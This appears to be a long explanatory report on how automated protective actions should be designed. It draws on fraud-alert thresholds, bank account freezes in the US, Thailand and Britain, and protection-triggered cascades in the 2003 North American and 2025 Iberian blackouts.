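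In the Pix simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues tested how overload affects a fixed rule by comparing it with a queue-aware one. Both rules sent payments to analysts above a score threshold. The fixed rule kept this threshold constant and automatically blocked the highest-scoring payments. The queue-aware rule raised the threshold as the queue lengthened and left all refusals to analysts. With six analysts, fraud took 12% of the money at risk under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule. With three analysts, the losses were about 32% and 31%, and 77% of the fixed rule's alerts timed out, so those payments went through by default. Neither rule blocked more payments as the queue grew, so the simulation confirms only that more fraud passes when analysts are overloaded.

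### Two experiments with cost-based decisions

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the two-action formula on computer-security alerts. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.091. They then simulated analysts following one of three rules on a public benchmark of network traffic. Under the first rule, analysts escalated an alert when the model's raw score reached 0.5. Under the second, they escalated at 0.7, to represent analysts who act only when the model seems confident. Under the third, they used calibrated probabilities and the threshold of 0.091.

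| Model | Escalate from | Missed attacks | Needless escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5, raw | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7, raw | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.091, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 0.5, raw | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7, raw | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
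| Random forest | 0.091, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based threshold reduced the total cost by 83% for one model and 93% for the other, compared with the 0.5 rule. It also had a lower total cost at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. But the researchers changed the threshold and calibrated the scores at the same time, so the results do not show how much each contributed. More than half the records in the benchmark's standard test set are attacks. Attacks are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so needless escalations would make up much more of the total cost there.

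The experiment used only simulated analysts, who never ran out of time. With the random forest, the cost-based rule produced 50% more needless escalations than the 0.5 rule, and each of these escalations added the same cost however many came before it. The analysts could only escalate or close an alert, so the experiment cannot show where blocking should start.

In *ALARM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how the best share of cases to send to people changes with the cost of their time. Their system used five language models that accept images, and classified 432 pictures of wounds into seven types. It scored its uncertainty about each picture by how much the models' descriptions and interpretations differed, and by how likely the models were to change their answers on reflection. The pictures with the highest uncertainty would go to a human expert.

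When human labour cost 0.07 or less in the study's own units, the best share of pictures to send to people was about 30%. This share dropped to 15% at a cost of around 0.08, and to 5% as the cost rose further. A small error in estimating the cost of people's time could therefore halve the recommended workload. In this dataset, the three shares are about 130, 65 and 22 pictures, so the exact costs at which the drops occur may be partly due to chance.

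The figures are also hard to apply to a bank. The calculation weighed people's time against any accuracy lost by using the combined uncertainty score instead of its best single component, and left out the harm done by wrong classifications. The researchers also assumed that human experts are more accurate than the models, but did not test any experts. The study supports the general point that more expensive reviewers should receive fewer cases, but 30%, 15% and 5% are not targets for other systems.

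### Keeping the choice open while evidence arrives

The thresholds so far assume that the bank must decide at once. If more evidence is on its way, an action that the bank can still reverse has an additional advantage, which economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea. A piece of land left wild this year can still be developed next year, but development may be impossible to undo. Someone who develops it now gives up the chance to use what people will learn about its value in the meantime. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this chance never has a negative value, and that the argument does not require any dislike of risk. For a bank trying to minimise costs, it can be written as:

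value of waiting = lowest expected cost if deciding now − expected value of the lowest cost after the evidence arrives

Leaving human reviewers aside, blocking a payment immediately on the alarm with an 8% chance of being true has an expected cost of £46. Suppose the bank instead holds the payment for an hour while automated checks run on the recipient's account. Nine times in ten the checks lower the chance of fraud to 1%, and the bank releases the payment at an expected cost of £10. One time in ten they raise it to 71%, and the bank blocks the payment at an expected cost of £14.50. The average is £10.45, which is £35.55 less than blocking immediately, so the hold is better if the delay itself costs less than £35.55.

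Waiting has no value if the evidence cannot change the decision. If the checks could move the probability only to 6% or 10%, the bank would block either way. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. A hold is therefore useful only if a person or system investigates during it.

Waiting can be the wrong choice when delay itself does irreversible damage. The OECD's example is climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but the warming that occurs while they wait is also irreversible. In the payment example, the bank might let the suspicious transfer go through and hope to recall it once the checks finish. This raises the expected cost by £71 times the chance that the money has moved on by then. If that chance is above about one half, blocking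 at once is better. In a Pix fraud case that Zeimarani and colleagues describe, the first accounts to receive the money forwarded it within two to four minutes.

A hold can also permanently harm an honest customer, such as the car buyer whose seller finds someone else. The calculation should include the cost of that delay, which may use up the whole £35.55. When the choice is one of degree, such as how low to set a spending limit, the prospect of learning more does not always justify greater caution. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) found that it does so for every kind of new information only under restrictive conditions.

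### Three objections to weighing costs

A bank can estimate what it loses to fraud, but it mostly has to guess how much a stopped payment harms a customer. It can still test whether the decision changes across a range of plausible costs. If a wrongful block costs between £50 and £400, the alarm with an 8% chance of being true should go to review at either end of the range. The decision changes only when the probability that the alarm is true is between 0.8 and 0.975. At 0.9, a review costs £10, while blocking costs an average of £5 at the low end of the range and £40 at the high end. Reviewing therefore wastes £5 if the low figure is right, but blocking wastes £30 if the high one is. Review is the safer choice at that probability until the bank has a better estimate.

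In the Pix simulation, varying the assumed cost of a wrongful refusal from half to ten times the original figure did not change the ranking of the rules. The accuracy of the scores mattered far more. With the least accurate scores, the automatic blocking rule refused about 423,000 honest payments. Missed fraud and harm to honest customers together came to 7.8 times the money at risk, much worse than doing nothing.

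Blocking also makes errors harder to count. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes that a bank may discover that a purchase is fraudulent only if it approves the purchase. The bank can estimate the number of errors by sending reviewers a random sample of the payments it would have blocked.

Another objection is that whoever sets the threshold may not bear the costs. Elkan's card example counts only the bank's losses, so a wrongful refusal costs $20 plus a lost fee, whatever the customer was trying to buy. Suppose a wrongful block costs £400 in total, but only £50 of that falls on the bank. The bank will then block once the probability of fraud reaches 0.8, although counting everyone's costs would put the threshold at 0.975. The bank can also intervene too little. If it bears only £100 of a £1,000 fraud, it will start reviewing at 0.1 instead of 0.01, and will let the alarm with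 an 8% chance of being true pass without review. Similarly, when a relay disconnects a power line to protect it, the rest of the grid may bear the consequences.

Rules that make banks reimburse fraud victims correct only the second bias. To correct the first, banks must count customers' losses when they set the threshold, or regulators must make banks bear more of those losses. Brazil has moved partly in this direction. Since 18 September 2026, a payment institution that marks a user as a suspected fraudster has been responsible for the marking, and the user can contest it and get a decision within seven days.

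A third objection is that adding up costs can let many small savings outweigh severe harm to a few people. Suppose honest customers average one false alarm each per year. If the alarms fall at random, about 0.4% of customers will have five or more. If they all fall on a tenth of customers, perhaps those with irregular incomes or family abroad, nearly 10% of all customers will. The total cost at £50 per false alarm is the same in both cases, because the number of alarms is the same.

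Giving more weight to repeated or severe harm helps, but large enough gains elsewhere can still outweigh that harm. A firmer approach is to set hard limits on the harm to each person and minimise total losses within those limits. For example, a bank could require a person to examine the case before any customer loses access to money for food and rent for more than a day. It could also require a person to decide all of a customer's later cases after their second false alarm in a year.

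Such limits will let some fraud through, and its victims can also suffer severe harm. A bank could therefore have a reviewer check any payment that would empty a customer's savings, however low its score. How strict to make these limits is a moral judgement, but the bank can estimate the cost of each by comparing the lowest total cost with and without it.

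## Limiting the reach and length of a block: frozen bank accounts

The threshold for blocking depends on how much harm a wrongful block would do, and the bank determines much of that harm when it designs the block. The same alarm, with the same chance of being false, can lead a bank to hold one payment or freeze a whole account. Holding a £200 payment for an afternoon is usually a nuisance, but freezing the account that receives a customer's wages until she can get through to an office that rarely answers its phone could make her lose her home.

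### Five choices in designing a block

The designer has to decide what a block or hold covers, how long it lasts, what evidence it needs, whether the bank tells the customer, and how the customer can get it lifted.

| Choice | Limited version | Sweeping version | What the limited version risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One payment, or the disputed amount | The whole account, or every account a person has | A criminal moves the rest of the money |
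| How long it lasts | A set time | Until someone lifts it | Time runs out before the bank knows enough |
| Evidence | Facts about this case | One automated indicator | The money leaves while staff gather facts |
| Notice | Immediate, with reasons | Late or none | A criminal learns that the bank suspects him |
| Lifting | The bank's own staff, at any hour | Another organisation, on application | A criminal talks his way out |

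If £200 of a £3,000 balance is suspicious, holding only the £200 leaves the customer money for rent and food. Freezing the whole account blocks that money too, and freezing her accounts at other banks as well leaves her nothing to fall back on.

The longer a block lasts, the more honest customers are locked out at once. A bank that wrongly freezes 300 accounts a week and takes a week to clear each one has about 300 honest customers locked out at any moment. If it clears each account in half a day, the number falls to about 21, with the same number of wrongful freezes.

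Notice also affects what evidence the bank receives. An honest customer often has the document that would clear her, such as the advertisement for the car she is buying, but she can't offer it if she doesn't know the bank has stopped her payment.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment insurance and other benefits onto prepaid debit cards. The law required the bank to investigate when a cardholder reported a payment she had not made. The bank largely stopped investigating these reports that autumn, according to a *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

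Until 28 September, an investigator could compare the place of the disputed payment with the cardholder's home, watch footage from a cash machine or contact the cardholder for more information. Reports of theft had surged over the summer, and on that date the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, refused the refund and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the money still in the account.

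A rule that acts on any one of three indicators will wrongly act on more honest reports than two-out-of-three voting. If each indicator applied to 5% of honest reports, independently of the others, 14% of honest reports would meet at least one indicator and 0.7% would meet at least two. The bank had reason to expect mistakes, because in an internal presentation that month it acknowledged that findings of fraud "would require a detailed review of specific accounts", which it called unmanageable given the volume.

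The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* acknowledges that a significant number of criminals had obtained benefits and then reported false thefts to get more money. The order counts about 188,000 reports from customers whom the bank had wrongly turned down based on the filter's result alone. Without a count of the false reports that the filter stopped, this figure does not show how accurate the filter was.

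A frozen account also could not receive new benefit payments, so the harm grew during the freeze, which lasted weeks and sometimes months. Some cardholders missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. Because of a technical problem, the accounts that the filter picked out from 4 October to 2 December did not freeze as the bank intended. On about 17 December the bank froze most of them together, acting on alarms that were up to ten weeks old. A responder can avoid this if its alarms expire and it must check again before acting on an old one.

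The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 reports from Californians that it had already investigated and paid, then reversed its decisions and took the money back. The filter was a cruder test than the investigations it overruled. A bank should weigh a later alarm against an investigation that supports the customer, rather than let the alarm replace it. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for customers who asked it to reconsider.

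For Californians, getting an account unfrozen was harder still. The bank's refusal letters did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 it sent a second letter several days after the freeze began, but it never told some customers at all. The bank generally required customers to prove their identity again to the state's employment department instead of to the bank. In July 2020 that department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank was in frequent contact with the department that summer but did not warn it about the filter. Customers could bypass the department only if a hardship complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

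In March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block that cardholders could lift by verifying their identity directly with the bank. The filter was no more accurate than before, and until June the bank still refused refunds based on the filter alone. But a cardholder blocked by mistake could now regain access without waiting months.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The CFPB's order also requires the bank to repay wrongly refused claims, pay each affected customer a lump sum for the time without access, and offer individual reviews to those who lost more. The CFPB expected this to cost the bank hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank may still use a filter to raise alarms, but it must not freeze a benefit account or reject a report of theft based on a filter's result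 alone. It must also let Californians try to verify their identity directly with the bank, including at branches.

### Thailand's suspensions along the money trail

A mule account is one that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on, often with the owner's help. In September 2025, Thai police and banks were tracing stolen money further and suspending accounts that had received transfers from mule accounts. According to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025), the central bank acknowledged that this wider tracing affected a larger number of ordinary people.

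Many of the affected account holders were shopkeepers. In The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), a police commander explained that criminals had begun buying goods from unsuspecting sellers and reselling them for cash. In another trick, they sent 100,000 baht (about £2,300) to a child's account, claimed it was a mistake and persuaded the child to forward it.

These cases are only partly false positives. The alarm correctly detected that stolen money had reached the seller's account, but it was a mistake to treat the seller as a possible accomplice. Better tracing would find more sellers like this, so the remedy has to be a change to the decision rule and the design of the block.

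Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts from 7 to 11 September, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Officials said this was not a significant increase, which is hard to reconcile with the central bank's remark about wider tracing. Public alarm spread much further than the suspensions. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) shows food sellers with signs refusing bank transfers and describes long queues at cash machines. The central bank later confirmed that fear of freezes had caused unusual cash withdrawals and said that payment habits had returned to normal by October, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

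The sellers' reaction made sense, because a satay vendor cannot tell which customer is paying with stolen money, and one such payment might cut her off from her takings for days. Thai PBS World reported complaints from small retailers that banks had frozen their accounts with little or no warning or means of redress. People who are never blocked also change their behaviour when they cannot predict a block or see how to get it lifted, so a bank that counts only the customers it has blocked will underestimate the harm.

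The authorities responded by changing several of the five choices. They told banks to hold only the suspicious amount, notify customers by text or banking app the same night, and explain what to do next. Someone who complained and turned out to have no link to fraud would regain access within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. The central bank also promised a system to release innocent customers' accounts without waiting for a complaint.

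Khaosod English reports a shorter time, two hours, with reviews at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. The two promises are compatible if the two hours begin when a review starts. A seller who complains at 8 p.m. would then wait 15 hours for the next review and up to two more for the result.

The digital ministry maintained that the rules had always covered only the suspicious amount. It explained in The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025) that the rest of the account should remain usable and that freezing all of it requires a formal seizure order. But the central bank found that some police orders were for more than the account contained, so the balance appeared negative. Suppose a seller receives 20,000 baht of stolen money and spends 15,000 on new stock before the order arrives. Holding 20,000 baht locks up the 5,000 she has left and perhaps the next 15,000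 she earns. To prevent this, a bank could limit the hold to part of the current balance and leave new income alone.

### What the Thai figures measure

Officials defended the suspensions by pointing out that few people who complained had proved innocent. Of just over 100 cases reviewed on 14 September, banks released 11. In a separate count, more than 1,300 people had asked the government's anti-scam centre to unlock their accounts. Of these, 300 had supplied the necessary details, and 10% of those 300 had their accounts unlocked. Neither count shows that only a tenth of the suspensions were mistakes.

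Both counts include only people who complained. Honest owners are probably more likely to complain than mules, which would make mistakes look more common than they were. But some honest owners will not have known how to complain, or will have given up. In the second count, about 1,000 applicants never received a verdict because they had not supplied the details, so the 30 or so releases were 10% of the cases examined but only 2% of all requests.

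An account that stayed suspended was not necessarily a mule account either. According to The Nation, most of those not released had a direct link to the stolen money, but a shop that sold a phone to a thief would also have such a link. In Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025), a central bank official gave "verification limitations" as another reason for the 11 immediate releases. Measuring the share of mistaken suspensions would require taking a random sample of all suspensions and following every case to its end.

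People also often repeat that Thailand froze three million accounts. At 10,000 a week that would take almost six years, and the figure appears to be a total of mule accounts built up over a longer period. Bangkok Post's *BoT clamps down on mule accounts* gives 1.75 million closed by December 2024. The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams After Public Losses* (2025), published days after the panic, reports the central bank governor's figure of over 2.8 million dealt with. Thairath Online's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) gives 3.56 million by the end of March 2026; "horse account" is the literal translation of the Thai term for a mule account.

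The total grew by about 28,000 a week between the first two dates, so it must include more than the 10,000 weekly suspensions. It is also a total of accounts rather than people, and the 1.75 million accounts belonged to 134,000 depositors, or about 13 each.

In December 2025 the central bank made some of the promised improvements permanent. Its new guidelines took effect on 17 December, according to a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025). Banks must classify customers by their risk of being mules or victims, and keep these classifications up to date. A bank could then treat a long-established noodle shop differently from a week-old account that receives the same sum. Banks must also respond clearly, fairly and swiftly to customers affected by fraud, for example with round-the-clock support and clear timeframes.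 A shopkeeper whose account is wrongly suspended needs those deadlines as much as a scam victim does, but she may get them only if banks count her as "affected by fraud".

### Britain's limited delay

The British power to delay suspicious payments, in force since October 2024, sets limits on all five choices. It covers one outgoing payment, so the rest of the customer's balance remains available. The FCA considers that the delayed money should stay in her account and count towards her interest, though she cannot spend it during the delay.

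The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes the change as up to 72 extra hours. Banks previously had to make or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day, and the extension raises the limit to four business days. If a customer orders the £9,000 transfer for a car on a Thursday, the bank may delay it until the end of the following Wednesday, but only if it establishes reasonable grounds for suspecting fraud by the end of Friday.

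The bank must also tell the customer by the end of Friday that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from her. The FCA wants the explanation to be detailed enough for her to understand the risk. The bank should not tell her if it begins to suspect that she is involved in the fraud, or if telling her would be unlawful. The FCA says customers will probably need to be able to reach a person by phone or in a branch. Once the bank knows that the payment should go ahead, it must not wait until the fourth day to make it. The bank must compensate the customer for interest and charges whether or not it eventually makes the payment.

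These limits protect the person sending money more than the person receiving it. The FCA's guidance sets no equivalent four-day limit for incoming payments. A bank may withhold the money if releasing it would breach money-laundering law, or while circumstances outside its control prevent it from finding out whether it would, but it should decide as quickly as practicable. A British shop that receives stolen money could therefore be closer to the Thai sellers' position.

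The separate rule on reimbursing victims covers up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so the receiving bank has a reason to be strict too. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to review its first year. *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of scams sent through Faster Payments, Britain's instant-transfer system, was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks and other payment firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

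The rule applied to every firm at once, so the reviewers had no unaffected firms to compare them with. Losses fell most at the firms that had the highest fraud rates beforehand, as one would expect if the rule worked, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. The power to delay payments took effect about three weeks after the reimbursement rule and may also have reduced losses. Frontier Economics did not evaluate that power because the PSR had left it out of the review's scope.

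Some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover and where scams increased. If the rule caused all of that increase, and scams not yet reported followed the same pattern as the reported ones, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still considers a gain likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

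The review found that stronger controls had increased friction for honest payers in some cases, mostly for riskier payments and customers, including cryptocurrency purchases, transfers abroad, suspected mules and people who might be vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. One provider's data suggested that extra approval screens might make some people abandon payments started through other companies' apps, but the overall completion rate was broadly stable. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but total payments could grow even if a small number of people were severely harmed.

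The reviewers had too little data to estimate the cost of the friction, so they left it out of their estimate of the net benefit. A rough calculation suggests that it could matter. If each wrongly stopped payment costs £50, between 340,000 and 580,000 extra mistakes a year would cancel the gain of £17 million to £29 million. Scam payments now average about 35,000 a month, or 420,000 a year, so roughly one extra wrongful stop for each scam payment that gets through would cancel the gain. That ratio is not high when most alarms are false. The FCA already expects banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long and with what result, and these records could provide much of the missing evidence.

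The longer-term trend is also unclear. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports losses of £316 million to authorised push payment fraud in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. These figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which counts cases by the date a bank closed them and includes business and international payments. The review counted domestic consumer scams by the date they happened, so both results could be right. The PSR will consult on changes in December 2026 and decide in May 2027. The plan in its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) covers unresolved claims, data on the platforms that fraudsters use and consistency between firms, but does not mention the harm caused by delaying legitimate payments.

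### The case for a wider freeze

Limited blocks let some stolen money escape. The Thai central bank's governor said that victims take more than 18 hours on average to realise what has happened, while the money leaves in three minutes. A hold on the first account will therefore usually come too late. The 3.56 million accounts in the Thai running total held about 8 billion baht, an average of only about 2,250 baht (roughly £50) each. An official defended the wide reach of the freezes by saying that the money has passed through many other transactions by the time a victim complains.

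Holding one payment at a time has a similar weakness. According to UK Finance, victims of romance scams, in which the fraudster poses as a partner, make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. A bank that considers each payment separately may see nothing alarming in any of them, and stopping one does not protect the money still in the account.

Holding money in many accounts does less harm if the bank can quickly release what belongs to innocent people. Suppose a victim's 100,000 baht is split equally among ten accounts, six belonging to mules and four to shopkeepers. If the bank waits for evidence about each owner, the mules may withdraw their 60,000 baht first. If it holds all ten amounts at once, it can save that money, but the shopkeepers lose the use of theirs. At an assumed cost of 500 baht a day for each shopkeeper, a seven-day hold costs the four of them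 14,000 baht, while a one-day hold costs them 2,000. Holding money from 28 shopkeepers for one day would therefore do as much harm as holding it from four for a week. One-day holds are possible only if the bank has enough staff to finish its reviews in that time.

Even a quick review does not settle who should bear the loss of the shopkeepers' 40,000 baht, which was stolen from the victim but which the shopkeepers accepted in exchange for goods. Under Britain's reimbursement rule, an eligible victim can get a refund from the banks without anyone taking money back from a shop. The banks then bear the cost and may pass it on to their customers, and the criminals still have the goods.

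Thai authorities have also considered blocking people instead of accounts. Under draft criteria described by Thairath Online, once the authorities identified the owner of a mule account, every bank would suspend all of that person's accounts, including access to cash machines. The draft also called for freezing high-risk accounts before any victim complained. Suspending every account would stop someone with 13 accounts from switching to the next one. But a person wrongly identified would have no account left to buy food with, so such a block needs much stronger evidence than a hold on one amount, as well as a fast way to correct mistakes. Criteria that Thailand published in 2026 cover both adding names to the list and removing them, according to Thairath Online.

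## Checking whether a protective action spreads the disturbance: power grids

A wrongly frozen bank account mainly hurts its owner and the people she pays. On a power grid, disconnecting one piece of equipment also changes the current, voltage or frequency at others, and their protective devices may then disconnect them too. The designer of a grid responder therefore needs to work out how its action changes other devices' readings. For example, if a device disconnects a solar plant because the voltage is too high, the designer should check whether losing the plant raises the voltage further at nearby equipment, since that can start a cascade even when the original alarm was correct.

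The check should also cover quantities that the device does not measure. Disconnecting customers when the frequency is low helps restore it, but also tends to raise the voltage, and other devices respond to that.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Engineers call an automatic disconnection a trip. Suppose each trip causes r further trips on average. One initial trip then leads to r more, those lead to r², and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the initial trip, is

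1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9 and 20 at r = 0.95. Small changes that nobody notices on an ordinary day can therefore make a grid much more fragile. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and a single trip can set off a cascade that stops only when little is left to disconnect. But even at r = 1.2, many initial trips will happen to cause no others, so a run of harmless trips is weak evidence that a grid is safe.

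The value of r depends on how much each trip disturbs the grid and how many other devices are close to their thresholds. Suppose solar plants disconnect at high voltage, each trip raises the voltage by half a kilovolt, and the plants' thresholds are spread evenly, with one in each kilovolt. Each trip then causes 0.5 more on average, so r is 0.5. If the owners have copied one another's settings and ten thresholds fall within the same kilovolt, r rises to 5 when the voltage reaches that range.

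An operator can estimate r from past events. If 100 trips with outside causes led to 25 more, each of the 125 trips caused 0.2 others on average. But this estimate reflects only the grid's condition during those events. r can be higher on a stressed grid, where more devices are near their thresholds, and it can rise during a cascade as the voltage or current moves further from normal.

### Heavy load mistaken for a fault in 2003

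On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Several heavily loaded lines in Ohio had sagged into trees and disconnected, and their power shifted to other lines. Many of those lines had distance relays, which detect short circuits by dividing the voltage by the current. A short circuit gives a low result because the current surges and the voltage collapses, but heavy load can also lower the result. If the current doubles and the voltage drops by 10%, the result falls by 55%.

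The joint US–Canadian investigation found that a relay on Sammis–Star, an important Ohio line, tripped for this reason although the line had no fault. The cascade then spread beyond the operators' control.

Disconnecting Sammis–Star so quickly was unnecessary, because an overloaded line heats up slowly enough for operators to step in. American standards now require relay settings that tolerate heavy load, typically at least 150% of a line's emergency rating.

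### How losing solar plants raised the voltage in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off about 55 million people, mostly in Spain and Portugal. It spread through high voltage rather than overloaded lines. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, describes it as the first blackout of this kind in Europe.

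Reactive power helps explain how the disturbance spread. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows into the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines and back out again in every cycle. Engineers call this flow reactive power. It delivers no net energy, but it affects the voltage. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and coils absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

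According to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter. A line therefore lowers the voltage when it is heavily loaded and raises it when it is lightly loaded.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. If a plant disconnected, the grid lost that absorption. The lines that had carried the plant's output then carried less power, so they absorbed less reactive power too. Both effects raised the voltage, which could then disconnect the next plant. EPRI (2025), an American research institute, notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this capability.

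In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, power and voltage twice swung across the grid for several minutes. Operators followed an agreed procedure to calm the swings. They reconnected about ten lines, which spread the same power over more lines, and cut exports to France. They also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the swings had pulled the voltage down. The swings stopped, but all these measures tended to raise the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, warns other countries to check their own established procedures for such side effects.

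Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, estimated this effect in a simulation. The voltage at the Carmona substation near Seville would have gone out of control once the grid lost 1,268 MW of generation. If operators had reversed their switching of lines and reactors, it would have taken a loss of 2,964 MW, but the swings might also have returned. The power companies Endesa and Iberdrola, which have an interest in who gets the blame, commissioned the work.

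From 12:32 the voltage rose quickly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. Smaller plants, probably including many rooftop panels, disconnected or cut their output before the large trips began.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
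| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Many further trips |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses | |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. According to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account, the voltage on the main grid there was below 418 kilovolts (kV) before the trip and rose to 424 kV afterwards. The rise used up about a third of the gap between the earlier voltage and Spain's operating limit of 435 kV.

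The three groups of trips took about 20 seconds and removed 2,010 MW. Each group removed more power than the one before, by factors of about 2.0 and 1.3, which fits a cascade with r above 1. The factors are only a rough guide to r, because they compare megawatts instead of numbers of trips, and the voltage was already rising for other reasons.

### Protection that was too tight or too quick

The main grid's voltage was within its limits when the Granada transformer tripped, but the protection measured the voltage on the transformer's lower-voltage side, where the normal level is about 220 kV. Such transformers have adjustable settings, called taps, that change the ratio between the two voltages. Suppose the taps keep the lower side at 230 kV while the main grid is at 385 kV. If the main grid rises to 418 kV before the taps move, the lower side reaches about 250 kV, above its normal upper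 limit of 245 kV.

Tap changers are deliberately slow so that they don't wear out by following every fluctuation. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives a typical delay of 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment. On the morning of the blackout, the grid voltage sometimes rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

EPRI and Red Eléctrica both think this is the likely explanation for the Granada trip. Their agreement carries some weight because EPRI's review was sponsored by Endesa and Iberdrola, whose interests compete with those of Red Eléctrica, the grid operator. But EPRI warns that many of the devices that tripped early had no detailed recordings. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* says that in October 2025 investigators still did not know why the Badajoz plants, or most of the plants in the group that followed, had tripped.

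If the explanation is right, the voltage really was too high at the point of measurement, so the Granada trip was not a false positive in the ordinary sense. Disconnecting the transformer may have protected the equipment there, but it harmed the grid, which needed those plants to keep absorbing reactive power.

ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings broke the applicable rules or did not suit the system's needs. Some thresholds were below the voltage that plants had to withstand. Others had no delay, so a brief spike could disconnect a plant. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that the panel wants grid operators to check the thresholds and minimum delays, including those on shared equipment such as the Granada transformer.

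Red Eléctrica points to a confusion between the voltages a plant must withstand and those at which it must disconnect, which may explain some of the tight settings. A Spanish order from 2020 requires plants on the 400 kV grid to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour and up to 480 kV briefly. If an engineer sets the trip at exactly 440 kV, a small measuring error can disconnect the plant too early. Red Eléctrica says some plants lacked a margin of at least 2% or a long enough delay.

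Spain's rules also left little margin between normal operation and disconnection. The grid could operate at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, but some older plants were required to stay connected only up to that same 435 kV. Those plants could therefore disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded the permitted range without breaking the rules.

Warnings came between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, when two railway transformers in the province of Zaragoza tripped while the main grid's voltage was within limits. The Granada transformer later did the same. The panel now recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation, so that they can correct bad settings one at a time, before a wider disturbance triggers many of them together.

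### Why load shedding failed and reactors came too late

A grid's frequency falls when generation no longer meets demand. To stop the fall, automatic load shedding disconnects customers in stages. On the day of the blackout, Spain's scheme began at 49.5 hertz by disconnecting about 2,000 MW of pumps that hydroelectric plants use to store water. It disconnected another 588 MW of pumps at 49.3 hertz, then factories and other customers at 49 hertz.

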